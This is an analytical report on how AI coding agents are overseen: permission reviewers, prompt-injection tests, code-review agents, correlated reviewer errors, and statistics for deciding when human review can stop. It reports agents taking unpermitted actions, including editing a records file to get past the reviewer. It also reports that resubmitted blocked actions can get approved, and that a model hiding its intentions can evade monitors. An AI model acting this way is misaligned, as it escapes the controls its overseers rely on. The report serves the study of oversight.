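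OpenAI's Auto-review denied 90.3% of artificial overeager actions and 99.3% of artificial prompt-injection attempts to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. The prompt-injection figure fell to 90.2% when Trębacz and colleagues included destructive deletions and data tampering, though they considered most of the additional misses too minor to block. They also report that Auto-review approved 99.1% of sampled real requests that users had approved. This measures convenience, since a reviewer that approved everything would have scored 100%.

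Anthropic also had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, insert artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some successful attacks, Anthropic strengthened auto mode against them, and the miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Part of that improvement came on attacks Anthropic had already seen. On a separate set Apollo withheld, auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If it had started at 12% on that set too, it would have ended at about 8%, so most of the improvement seems to carry over to new attacks of a similar kind.

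Among flagged real sessions, serious unrequested harm occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved ones and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The model that graded them counted harm as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. This comparison is harder to interpret because users chose their own mode. If people prefer manual approval for riskier work, it would look worse than it is.

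Anthropic also does not report what share of each mode's sessions its safety systems flagged. If the systems flagged auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones (6.3 divided by 2.4), the flagged sessions would imply more harm per session in auto mode. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the published figures don't rule it out.

### Tests where the user's permission is unclear

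In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode as it stood in April 2026, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent. They wrote 128 requests for routine operations work, such as cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old files. Each had a sensible purpose, but many were vague about the details, such as "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". The simulated system also contained similar items that the agent was supposed to leave alone, such as a colleague's job for the same ticket.

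The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them went beyond what the benchmark permitted. Auto mode let 115 of the 142 through, a miss rate of 81%. It also blocked 20% of the permitted actions. The agent completed 32.8% of tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks.

Fifty-one of the misses never reached the reviewer because auto mode does not check edits inside the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting an item, it edited the file where the simulated system kept its records. The test environment made this unusually easy by keeping that file in the project folder, but some real teams also keep the configuration of live systems there. Of the actions it did see, the reviewer missed 64 of the 91 unpermitted ones (70%) and blocked 32% of the permitted ones.

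Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their result directly with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets close together. Auto mode has also changed since April. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same 128 tasks in November on newer versions of three products. The reviewer in Claude Code 2.1.311 approved 54% of forbidden actions, the one in Codex 0.164.0 approved 93%, and the one in Alibaba's Qwen Code 0.26.1 approved 80%. Claude Code's reviewer was hardly more likely to block a forbidden action than a permitted one, and the other two were slightly less likely to.

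The reviewers' errors were understandable, because for 132 of the 143 forbidden actions, the rule against the action appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For instance, a user might ask the agent to remove old files from a range of tickets without mentioning that colleagues' files were off limits. Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request specifying which items the agent could change, and showed the reviewers the same actions again.

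| Product | Forbidden actions approved, original request | With the limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | With the limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, which almost never happens when a company just makes a reviewer stricter or more lenient. Using a stronger model did not have this effect. Codex's reviewer missed 77 of 84 forbidden actions with its usual model and 82 with a stronger one. Claude Code's misses fell from ten of 24 to one with Claude Opus 5.5, but only because that model refused all the second-stage questions and Claude Code treats a missing answer as a block.

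By Anthropic's own standard, the reviewer should have blocked many of these actions even though it never received the rule. Auto mode's instructions treat anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one of Anthropic's published examples of an action to block, an agent is told "cancel my job" and picks the job with the closest name. A reviewer that applied this standard strictly would interrupt much legitimate work, so it is better to get the limits from the user at the start. When Yang and colleagues reran the full tasks with the limits stated, the agents proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs.

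These stated limits were complete and correct because they came from the benchmark's answer key. Real users will forget to state some limits. Even so, writing a sentence about whose files an agent may delete takes very little effort compared with reviewing every deletion.

Reviewers that knew the rules still made errors, often because they could not see tool output. A command to cancel a job may contain only a number, while the owner's name appears in the output of an earlier search. Yang and colleagues ran a common test procedure with nine models, in which reviewers that knew the rules missed 60% of the forbidden cancellations without tool output and 4% with it. Such errors are a drawback of Anthropic's decision to hide tool output from its reviewer, and a company that worries more about mistakes than about attackers might reasonably choose to show it.

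In one run with the limits stated, Codex's reviewer gave 76 of the 84 forbidden actions a low rating for authorisation. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually noting that the action was small or reversible. If an organisation wants a limit to be absolute, the reviewer's policy must state that low risk does not excuse a violation.

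The same reviewer can also judge the same action differently from one round to the next. Across three rounds, Claude Code's reviewer missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 forbidden actions. An agent may therefore get a blocked action approved by resubmitting it, which is another reason to return control to a person after repeated blocks.

### Attacks and concealment

In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. The attempts covered only 72 distinct scenarios, each repeated ten times. The result also reveals little about the reviewer, because the models themselves resisted almost all the attacks, with only 0.09% succeeding on average when Claude ran without it. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of attacks succeeded with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, so the reviewer and the sandbox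 together stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Anthropic notes that OpenAI released a newer version of Auto-review before the results came out.

Attackers can also adapt to a particular product, and a fixed set of scenarios does not test for this. According to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* (Crosley, 2026), a researcher named Rehberger reported an attack weeks after Anthropic published its result, and it worked against auto mode in three of five runs.

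Neither company presents its reviewer as a guarantee. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode is a big improvement for people who had switched off permission checks, but arguably a step back for anyone who reads every request carefully. OpenAI's testers misled Auto-review into approving commands that it should have stopped. Trębacz and colleagues add that Auto-review does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, which could write a harmless-looking request or do its damage inside the sandbox. They recommend other safeguards, including monitoring the model's written reasoning. However, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported in December that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

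### Agents that review code

An agent that reviews a pull request usually has time to run tests, but its job is harder than judging a single command because it must find bugs as well as signs of danger.

At Anthropic, several agents examine each pull request, each looking for a narrow class of problem. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton, the company's deputy chief information security officer, estimates that these automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the chat service claude.ai. All of those bugs had got past the checks in place at the time, so the estimate measures what the agents would have added to the earlier process. That is a useful gain, but about two-thirds of the bugs would still have got through.

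The estimate is based on known past failures, and Clinton does not say how Anthropic made it or how many false alarms the agents would have raised. The share of pull requests that receive substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% as Anthropic began requiring agents to prove that each finding was valid. This requirement should reduce false alarms, but these percentages don't show how many comments were right or how many bugs the agents missed.

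Results from public projects are less favourable. Chowdhury, Ferdous and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, studied 3,109 pull requests from a dataset of work by coding agents. Their main comparison covered those with comments but no formal verdict. Projects merged 45.20% of the 281 that only review agents had commented on, compared with 68.37% of the 1,176 that only people had commented on. Projects closed 34.88% of the first group without merging, and 21.60% of the second.

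This gap does not measure the agents' accuracy. The low merge rate is more likely to arise because people comment on the changes they want than because the agents stop bad ones, which would be a sign of success. If no maintainer is interested in a pull request, it may receive only automatic comments and then be abandoned whatever those comments say.

Chowdhury and colleagues also examined the agents' comments on the 98 agent-only pull requests that projects closed without merging. In 60.2% of these, fewer than about a third of the comments raised a substantial issue such as a crash, a security hole or a design problem. They conclude that noisy comments contribute to abandonment, but they did not examine comments on the merged pull requests, which might have been just as noisy. Their keyword method could also miss useful comments that were worded differently. More direct evidence comes from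 an earlier study they cite, which found that developers acted on 60% of comments from people but only 0.9% to 19.2% of comments from review agents, depending on the agent. At those rates, developers have good reason to stop reading the agents' comments, and they would then miss the correct warnings too.

### When reviewers share blind spots

An organisation that doubts one automated reviewer can add a second. How much this helps depends on whether the two miss the same bad outputs. Suppose 5% of outputs are bad and each reviewer misses 20% of them. With one reviewer, 1% of all outputs are bad and get released. If the second reviewer's misses are independent of the first's, both miss 4% of the bad outputs and the figure falls to 0.2%. If they miss exactly the same outputs, it stays at 1%.

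For cases in between, let m be each reviewer's miss rate and r the correlation between their misses, which is 0 when they are independent and 1 when they coincide. The share of bad outputs that both miss is

m² + r × m × (1 − m).

Applied to 10,000 outputs, of which 500 are bad, this gives:

| Correlation between misses | Share of bad outputs that both miss | Bad outputs that escape |
|---|---|---|
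| 0 | 4% | 20 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 60 |
| 0.77 | 16% | 82 |
| 1 | 20% | 100 |

The 0.77 is the average correlation between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, as reported in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026). The correlation was this high even though three different companies built the models. Correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3. The third row is an illustration of what strong correlation would do, not a prediction, because forecasting errors differ from misses at a gate and current models are newer than those tested.

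Models also fail together in other tests. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. A gate that lets any one reviewer block an output could stop errors that the majority misses, but it would also raise more false alarms.

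*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models tend to agree more often when they are wrong. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. As models improve, each may miss fewer errors, but adding a second model to check the same outputs may also help less. These agreement rates are limited evidence about gates, because they measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, while a gate that uses two models depends on how often both fail on the same output.

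Clinton says that Anthropic's narrow review agents do not share biases and blind spots, but gives no figures. Narrow assignments probably do reduce the overlap, since an agent looking for security holes will notice different things from one looking for slow code. But if only one agent looks for a given kind of fault, that fault has only one reviewer, however many agents read the pull request.

Missing information can cause any number of models to fail at once, as Krentsel and colleagues warned. Yang and colleagues tested nine models in ten configurations using a common procedure. Overall, the models approved 58% of the forbidden actions when the requests left out the limits, 9% when the requests included them, and 2% when the models also had tool output. Giving a second reviewer facts that the first one lacks may therefore help more than choosing a second reviewer from another company.

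An organisation can measure how much the two reviewers' errors overlap by showing both the same outputs with known faults. If each misses 20 of 100 faults and only four of the misses coincide, their errors look independent. If 15 coincide, the second reviewer catches five faults the first missed, and the organisation can compare that gain with the cost of running the second reviewer.

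## Deciding which cases go to a human

An organisation can review some cases and release the rest without review. In the simplest form of this selective release, the agent finishes a case and the system then scores the result using a routing signal. A routing signal is anything observable that helps to tell good outputs from bad ones, such as the confidence an agent states in its answer. The system releases the output if the score reaches a threshold and otherwise escalates the case to a person. Lowering the threshold raises coverage, the share of cases released without review, but usually lets more bad outputs through.

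### From the reject option to learning to defer

In 1970, Chow worked out when a pattern-recognition program should decline to answer. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) restates the rule, if declining is a fifth as bad as an error, the program should answer only when it is more than 80% likely to be right. This is the same as the p × d × L rule when the reviewer catches every mistake. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that Chow's rule does poorly when the probability estimates are far off.

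Later work on selective classification examined the trade-off across all thresholds using a risk-coverage curve. The curve plots the error rate among released cases as the system releases the most confident 10%, then the top 20%, and so on. With a good confidence signal, the curve starts low and climbs as the system releases cases it is less sure about, whereas with a worthless signal it stays flat at the agent's overall error rate.

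A risk-coverage curve doesn't measure what happens to the escalated cases. Learning to defer, which Madras and colleagues set out in 2018, also takes into account how accurate the person is. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) says the ideal rule is to hand over a case when the person is more likely to be right than the model. A model that is only 60% likely to be right should therefore keep the case if the person is 50% likely to be right.

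### The reliability of agent and reviewers together

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to finished work by AI agents. Its framework, READY, comes from the company Scale AI and measures how often the agent and its reviewers together get a case right.

Let c be the coverage (not the cost of a review, as in the earlier rule), a the accuracy of the released cases and h the share of escalated cases that end with the right result. Released cases that are right make up c × a of the total. People handle the remaining 1 − c and get a share h of them right. The reliability of the whole system is therefore

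R = c × a + (1 − c) × h.

Suppose the system releases 700 of 1,000 cases and 92% of them (644) are right. Reviewers get 85% of the other 300 (255) right, so R is 899 out of 1,000, or 89.9%. If reviewers get only 60% (180) right, R falls to 82.4%, even though the agent and the threshold haven't changed.

The success rate h differs from the catch rate because some escalated outputs were already right. If the agent alone would get 800 of the 1,000 cases right, and 644 of those are among the released ones, then 156 of the 300 escalated outputs are right and 144 are wrong. A reviewer who corrects 60% of the wrong ones and leaves the rest alone finishes with about 242 right, so h is 81%. With the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, h would be 59%. If a reviewer spoiled enough good outputs to finish with fewer than 156 right, the organisation would do better to release everything.

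The formula also gives the weakest reviewers an organisation can afford. To reach a target Y, h must be at least

(Y − c × a) / (1 − c).

To reach a target of 88% in the example, reviewers must get at least 78.7% of the escalated cases right. R is a weighted average of a and h, so it cannot exceed the higher of the two.

Many thresholds may meet the target, and READY chooses the cheapest. The agent runs on every case, so the average cost per case is the cost of a run plus (1 − c) times the cost of a review. If all reviews cost the same, the cheapest threshold is the one with the highest coverage. At $2 a run and $50 a review, reviewing 30% of cases costs $17 a case, and reviewing 20% costs $12.

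### What READY found in clinical audits

In a September 2026 study, Chatrath and colleagues gave 16 agent systems 750 questions about patient records. One question was whether a patient in intensive care had developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system answered yes, no or one of two kinds of "indeterminate", and stated its confidence as a percentage. That percentage was used to decide which cases would go to a human. The researchers chose each system's threshold on half of the cases, aiming five points above the target as a safety margin, then tested it unchanged on the other half.

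Without human review, GPT-5.4 got 72.8% of verdicts right on the first half and Claude Sonnet 5 got 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases, while Sonnet 5 needed it for 29.6%.

The main reason is that Sonnet 5's confidence was better at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. In a random pair of one right and one wrong verdict, the right one had the higher confidence 68% of the time for Sonnet 5 and 60% of the time for GPT-5.4. This measure is called AUROC, and guessing would score 50%. In the half of cases where each system was most confident, Sonnet 5 got 83.7% right and GPT-5.4 got 79.2%. Across the 16 systems, AUROC was almost unrelated to accuracy, so a leaderboard that ranks agents by accuracy is a poor guide to how much review each would need.

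No clinician reviewed any of the cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90% of escalated cases right, and repeated the analysis with other values:

| Assumed success rate of reviewers | Cases reviewed, Sonnet 5 | Cases reviewed, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 41.6% | 68.8% |
| 85% | 29.6% | 49.9% |
| 90% | 29.6% | 39.2% |
| 95% | 25.6% | 29.3% |
| 100% | 25.6% | 27.2% |

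The two systems are nearly equal with perfect reviewers but differ greatly with weak ones. Reviewers at 80% could not by themselves reach the 81% that the target and margin required, so the verdicts released without review had to be better than the reviewed ones, which requires a good signal.

The 90% assumption is demanding, because the published figures imply that each system's own verdicts were right in only about 55% of the cases it escalated. To reach 90%, reviewers would have to correct almost four in five of the wrong verdicts without overturning any right ones. The break-even rates, the lowest at which each policy still qualifies, are 67.7% for Sonnet 5 and 80.5% for GPT-5.4, which means correcting roughly 29% and 56% of the wrong verdicts. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 39% of silent defects. If clinicians did about as well, only Sonnet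 5's policy would still qualify.

Review rates at a single target can also mislead, because a threshold can only fall between the confidence values a system uses. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five values, and the only setting that met the target in development sent every case to a person. Qwen 3.7 Plus had the best AUROC of all 16 systems but needed human review for 61.9% of cases, because its nearest workable threshold overshot the target by 11 points. MiniMax M3 had the same accuracy and a lower AUROC but needed review for only 33.9%.

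The amount of human review needed also depends on how success is defined. When Chatrath and colleagues counted a case as successful only if the agent had also followed a sound process, the average share of cases sent to review across all systems and targets rose from 53.0% to 69.8%. At the 76% target, Sonnet 5 then needed review in 41.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 46.9%.

### Choosing a routing signal

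An agent's stated confidence is easy to collect. A threshold only needs good outputs to score higher than bad ones, so the number doesn't have to be accurate as a probability. An agent that is always 20 points too confident can still route cases well. But *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found that stated confidence depends on how the model is asked, and advises against routing on it alone.

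In the same tests, agreement between repeated answers distinguished right answers from wrong ones about twice as well, but took about ten times as much computation. For agents, agreement is harder to interpret, since an agent can make the same mistake every time. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) compared repeated runs of the same task on a scale where 1 means identical behaviour. Pairs of successful runs scored 0.95, and pairs of failed runs still scored 0.40. For one small model, agreement predicted success worse than chance on airline-booking tasks, because the model kept repeating plans that failed. Repeated runs also need a sandbox if the agent's actions have real effects.

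The length of a model's reasoning is easier to obtain as a signal, but it works only for some models. In *Fail Fast, or Ask* (2025), sending the 7.5% of questions with the longest reasoning to an expert cut one Qwen3 model's error rate on the rest from 3% to 1%. The same method brought no gain for OpenAI's o3.

A separate classifier can judge the finished work instead. Vercel and Meta route code changes with classifiers that rate risk. A risk rating can include both the chance of an error and the size of the loss, while an agent's confidence leaves out the size of the loss. A company that routes on confidence alone may release a database deletion because the agent is 95% sure about it and escalate a spelling correction because the agent is only 80% sure.

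Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, trained a small model to estimate from the record of an agent's run whether the run had succeeded. With errors limited to 10%, the model could automatically reject 30% of cases in customer-service-style tool use and 59% in web tasks. Certifying that an output was good enough to release was much harder, so a model like this mainly spares people from reading failed work. It had little success on code repair, because hidden tests decided the outcome and nothing in the record revealed their results.

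Fixed rules are the simplest signal. In READY's study, Chatrath and colleagues tested a policy that sent every "indeterminate" verdict to a person and applied a confidence threshold to the rest. They expected it to waste reviews, but it needed review for 48.9% of cases on average, compared with 53.0% for confidence alone. Indeterminate verdicts were right only 49% of the time and definite ones 76%, so the rule was catching many real errors. However, it would keep escalating indeterminate verdicts even if a newer model got them right. Confidence still helped to separate right from wrong within each kind of verdict, which is a good reason to use both the rule and a threshold. An organisation could, for example, always escalate actions where a mistake would be unacceptable and apply a threshold to everything else.

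### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control sets the threshold so that the average loss stays below a chosen limit. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues proved in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) that, under certain conditions, the method works with any model and any routing signal. The guarantee still holds when the signal is poor, but the system has to escalate more cases.

The method starts with n past cases whose correct results are known. For each possible threshold, count a loss of 1 for every bad output that the system would have released and 0 for everything else. Let k be the total. The method then picks the least cautious threshold for which

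(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the limit. The extra 1 treats the next case as if it might be bad. With 999 past cases and a limit of 1%, the threshold may let through at most nine bad outputs. With fewer than 99 cases, even a perfect record is not enough for a 1% limit, and the system must escalate everything.

The limit applies to all cases, including the escalated ones, which count as zero loss. If the system releases only 300 of every 1,000 cases, a 1% limit allows ten bad outputs among those 300, or 3.3% of them. The guarantee also doesn't cover reviewers' mistakes.

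An organisation may prefer to limit the error rate among released cases. The basic method can't guarantee such a limit, because it requires a loss that never rises as the threshold becomes more cautious, and this error rate can rise. *LEC* (2025) and Gan and colleagues use other procedures to control it.

No method can avoid escalating a minimum number of cases. If an agent's overall error rate is μ and the limit among released cases is α, then Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, shows that the system must escalate at least

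(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of them, even with a signal that picks out bad outputs perfectly. For an agent that is wrong 27.5% of the time, as Sonnet 5 was, a 10% limit means escalating at least 19.4%. Real signals fall well short of that ideal. READY's threshold sent 29.6% of Sonnet 5's cases to review, and about 16% of the released verdicts were still wrong.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the guarantee also averages over the possible sets of past cases, as well as over new cases, so an organisation with an unlucky set may exceed the limit. The guarantee averages over kinds of case too. In tests by Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), reported in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, about 12% of the fields in an agent's tool calls named a recipient or a payment account. If every error falls in those fields, a 1% overall limit allows an error rate of about 8% in them.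 They recommend a separate threshold for each kind of field, which requires enough past cases of each.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the new case and the past ones could have arrived in any order with equal probability. Many related methods make the stronger assumption that cases are independent, which is false for repeated attempts at the same task. Gan and colleagues applied a standard method of that kind to many attempts at 32 web tasks. It certified that a judge could decide 98% of cases with at most a 5% chance of exceeding the error limit. When they resampled whole tasks instead of single attempts, the judge exceeded the limit 17.5% of the time. A company whose past cases come mostly from a few customers or templates would have the same problem.

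### Where routing breaks

A confidence threshold can't stop an error the agent is confident about. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 hard coding tasks and then asked the same models to review the patches. Gemini 3 Pro predicted a 77% success rate, but only 22% of its patches worked. The other two models were also far too optimistic. Worse for routing, the predictions were barely better than chance at separating working patches from failed ones (AUROC 0.51 to 0.58).

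Asking the reviewing model to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the patch was correct, cut the share of failed patches that it rated at least 70% likely to work from 72% to 45%. For GPT-5.2-Codex, though, the change lowered confidence in good and bad patches about equally, so it would not have improved the choice of patches for human review. Agreement between the models was not a reliable signal either. When they predicted success before any work began, all three agreed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

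A threshold that worked on last month's cases may also fail on this month's if the inputs have changed. Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another on which the models' overall error rate exceeded the limit. In 14 of 16 such transfers, the error rate among the released outputs exceeded it too. The models, all fairly small, were most overconfident on the datasets where they made the most mistakes, so their confidence was a poor guide to whether the new cases were harder. Adjusting the threshold after each result did not help with these abrupt changes, but it worked much better when the inputs drifted gradually. A monitor given the correct result for every case certified none of the 16 transfers, but a company that already had all those results would have little need for routing.

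Escalated cases may be hard for people too. READY's simple formula uses one value of h, but Chatrath and colleagues point out that a stricter policy may leave reviewers with a harder mix of cases. How much this matters depends on the work. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) compared people and models on simple questions and found that they struggled with different kinds (the correlation between their accuracies was −0.64). People were worst at logical deduction, which models almost always got right, and good at counting objects in pictures, which models often got wrong. When strengths differ like this, people may do well on the cases the agent gets wrong, but neither will do well on a case that is hard because the record lacks a key fact.

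The routing policy can also affect reviewers' accuracy. In a user study, *Too Much of the Same* (2026) found that participants were less accurate on whichever kind of case made up most of their queue. After a long run of identical answers, they were more likely to switch to a wrong one. A reviewer whose queue is mostly bad outputs may therefore approve a bad output because so many rejections in a row seem unlikely.

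The number of cases sent to each reviewer also matters. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) cites a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, more than three times the usual load. A router could account for fatigue by sending people fewer cases, but *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) warns that the model then handles more of the work, which reduces oversight if the model is wrong. Its experiments used simulated experts, so the benefit for real reviewers is unknown.

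### Interventions during a run

READY studies decisions made after the agent has finished. Changing the threshold doesn't change what the agent did, so researchers can test hundreds of thresholds on the same saved runs without running the agent again.

This stops working when a person can step in partway through a run. Suppose a reviewer tells an agent at step five to use a different database. Every later step may then change, and the saved run doesn't show what the agent would have done after that instruction. Chatrath and colleagues say that an organisation must run or simulate each policy that allows such interventions from the start, and they leave large-scale tests to future work.

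It is also hard to know when to step in. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) distinguished signals that a task is hard from signals that a particular attempt is going wrong. Early in a run, the second kind was weak. After ten turns, the AUROC for some weaker models had risen to only 0.598, and for a stronger model it stayed at about 0.50 throughout. Kaddour and colleagues found a similar problem when they asked for predictions a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through. Claude Opus 4.5's confidence fell as the work went on in 97% of tasks, so a rule that called a person whenever confidence dropped would have interrupted almost every run. On average, its confidence fell slightly further in successful runs than in failed ones.

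## How many error-free cases justify removing review

An organisation that wants to release outputs without review needs evidence that few of them will be bad. Often its only evidence is a run of cases with no observed errors. How much that proves depends on the number of cases and on whether anyone would have noticed an error.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose every output has the same chance p of being bad, and outputs go wrong independently of each other. The chance that n outputs in a row are all good is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If this is 5% or less, an agent with a failure rate of p or higher would rarely produce such a run, so the organisation can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below p. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives

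n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

Since ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, n is roughly 3/p.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean cases needed | Time at 100 cases a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 3 days |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 30 days |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 300 days |

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to tests of whether AI models give harmful answers. The AdvBench benchmark has 520 prompts, which is enough to rule out a 1% rate of harmful answers if the model gives none, but far too few to rule out a rate of 0.1%.

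The 95% means that an agent with a 1% failure rate would pass a 299-case test only 5% of the time. The probability that an agent that passed is good enough also depends on how plausible a low failure rate was before the test, so it may not be 95%. An error-free run is particularly weak evidence for distinguishing one low failure rate from another. In one of Kaur's examples, the failure rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%. Someone who thought the two equally likely before the test should still give the 0.1% rate a 44% chance after 520 error-free cases.

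Demanding a perfect record also rejects many good agents. An agent that fails once in 1,000 cases fails at a tenth of the rate a 1% limit allows, yet it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 cases. With a longer test of 473 cases, the organisation can accept one failure at the same 95% confidence, and this agent would pass 92% of the time. This is valid only if the organisation chooses the longer test before it sees any results. *CORE-RL* (2026), which describes a method for testing automated control systems, explains that the number of cases needed grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches the limit.

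### Vercel's 671 unreviewed changes

Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes a trial in which 671 low-risk pull requests skipped review and engineers reverted none of them. Using the Wilson interval, a common approximation, Vercel gives an upper bound of 0.6% on the revert rate, well below its safety threshold of 1%. The exact bound from the zero-failure rule is 1 − 0.05^(1/671), or about 0.45%. The difference is mostly a matter of convention, since the Wilson interval allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side and the exact bound puts all 5% on one side.

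Both bounds meet the threshold, but a low rate can still mean many failures at Vercel's volume. The repository gets more than 400 pull requests a week, and 58% of them now merge without a human reviewer, or about 12,000 a year. A revert rate of 0.45% would mean about 54 reverts a year. Someone who initially treated every possible revert rate as equally likely should now expect only about a 50% chance that none of the next 671 changes will be reverted.

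Vercel also compared these changes with 513 low-risk changes that people reviewed, two of which were reverted (0.39%). It concluded that skipping review made no measurable difference. That is true, but the comparison could not have detected a modest difference. If review had no effect, both reverts would fall in the reviewed group 19% of the time. The exact upper bound on the reviewed group's revert rate is about 1.2%, so those changes would also have failed the 1% threshold. Authors could still ask for a review, so the two groups may have contained different kinds of work.

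Neither bound measures how much damage a bad change would do, or how often the changes contained faults that nobody noticed. The bounds also do not apply to high-risk changes, or to later changes if a different model writes or classifies them.

### Qualifying a policy on new cases

Error-free cases are weaker evidence if the team also used them to design the oversight policy. A team that tries hundreds of thresholds and keeps the best one is choosing it partly because it happened to suit those cases. For this reason, Chatrath and colleagues separate choosing a policy from qualifying it. The organisation fixes every part of the policy, runs it on cases not used in the design, and accepts it only if the lower confidence bound on its reliability clears the target.

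In the clinical study of 16 systems, GLM-5.2's policy sent only 10.9% of cases to review and reached an estimated 76.2% reliability on 375 new cases, just above the 76% target. The policy still failed because the lower bound on its reliability was 72.5%. Across all the systems and targets, only 46% of policies qualified when the researchers aimed exactly at the target during design, compared with 95% when they aimed five points above it. A safety margin means more review, however. To qualify, GLM-5.2 would have needed a margin of at least 7.5 points, which would have raised its review rate to 32.0%.

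After a failure, the organisation has to test any adjusted threshold on new cases, because the old ones have now influenced the design. It also has to run the agent again and requalify the policy after any material change to the model, its tools or the kind of work it does. An organisation that rents its model therefore needs to know when the vendor changes it.

The cases must also be independent, or the organisation must count them in groups. Suppose an agent handles 3,000 cases without a failure, 30 from each of 100 customers. If all of a customer's cases tend to succeed or fail together, the effective sample is about 100 cases, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3% instead of 0.1%. For milder dependence, a standard approximation divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of cases per customer and r is the correlation between their outcomes. With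 r at 0.1, the 3,000 cases count as about 770 independent ones, and the bound is about 0.4%. Repeated runs of one task need the same adjustment.

Published safety results often omit the information needed for this calculation. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined results at or near zero from several AI developers. OpenAI's came from repeated runs of a single task, while Anthropic's were counts of tasks that the model attempted 30 times each. Neither count can be used directly in the zero-failure rule, and a reported "0%" may be a small number rounded down.

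*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that an assessor who suspects that the tests resemble each other may become less confident as clean results accumulate. A reliable system would produce a very long clean run, but so would a set of nearly identical tests.

Repeated attempts weaken the evidence too. Suppose an organisation restarts its count after every failure and removes review once it has seen 299 consecutive clean cases. An agent with a 1% failure rate will reach that count after about 1,900 cases on average, without having improved. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a rule for accepting a system needs its own calibration if someone chose it after seeing the results.

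The simplest correction is to decide in advance how many attempts to allow and divide the 5% chance of error among them. With five attempts, each gets 1% and needs 459 clean cases instead of 299. The same correction applies when an organisation tests five agents and plans to use any that pass. The organisation can check results early without a correction if the only decision it might make at that point is to reject the agent, because this gives a bad agent no extra chance to pass.

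### Failures too rare to test for

Showing that a failure happens less than once in ten million cases takes about 30 million error-free cases. A system that handles 1,000 cases a day would need about 82 years to reach that number.

Engineers faced this problem decades ago in aircraft and nuclear plants. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. One copy would run for more than a million years on average before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce this to 114 years. They also asked whether engineers could predict a program's reliability from how quickly its failure rate fell as they fixed bugs. For six real programs, finding the last bug that had to be fixed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years of testing.

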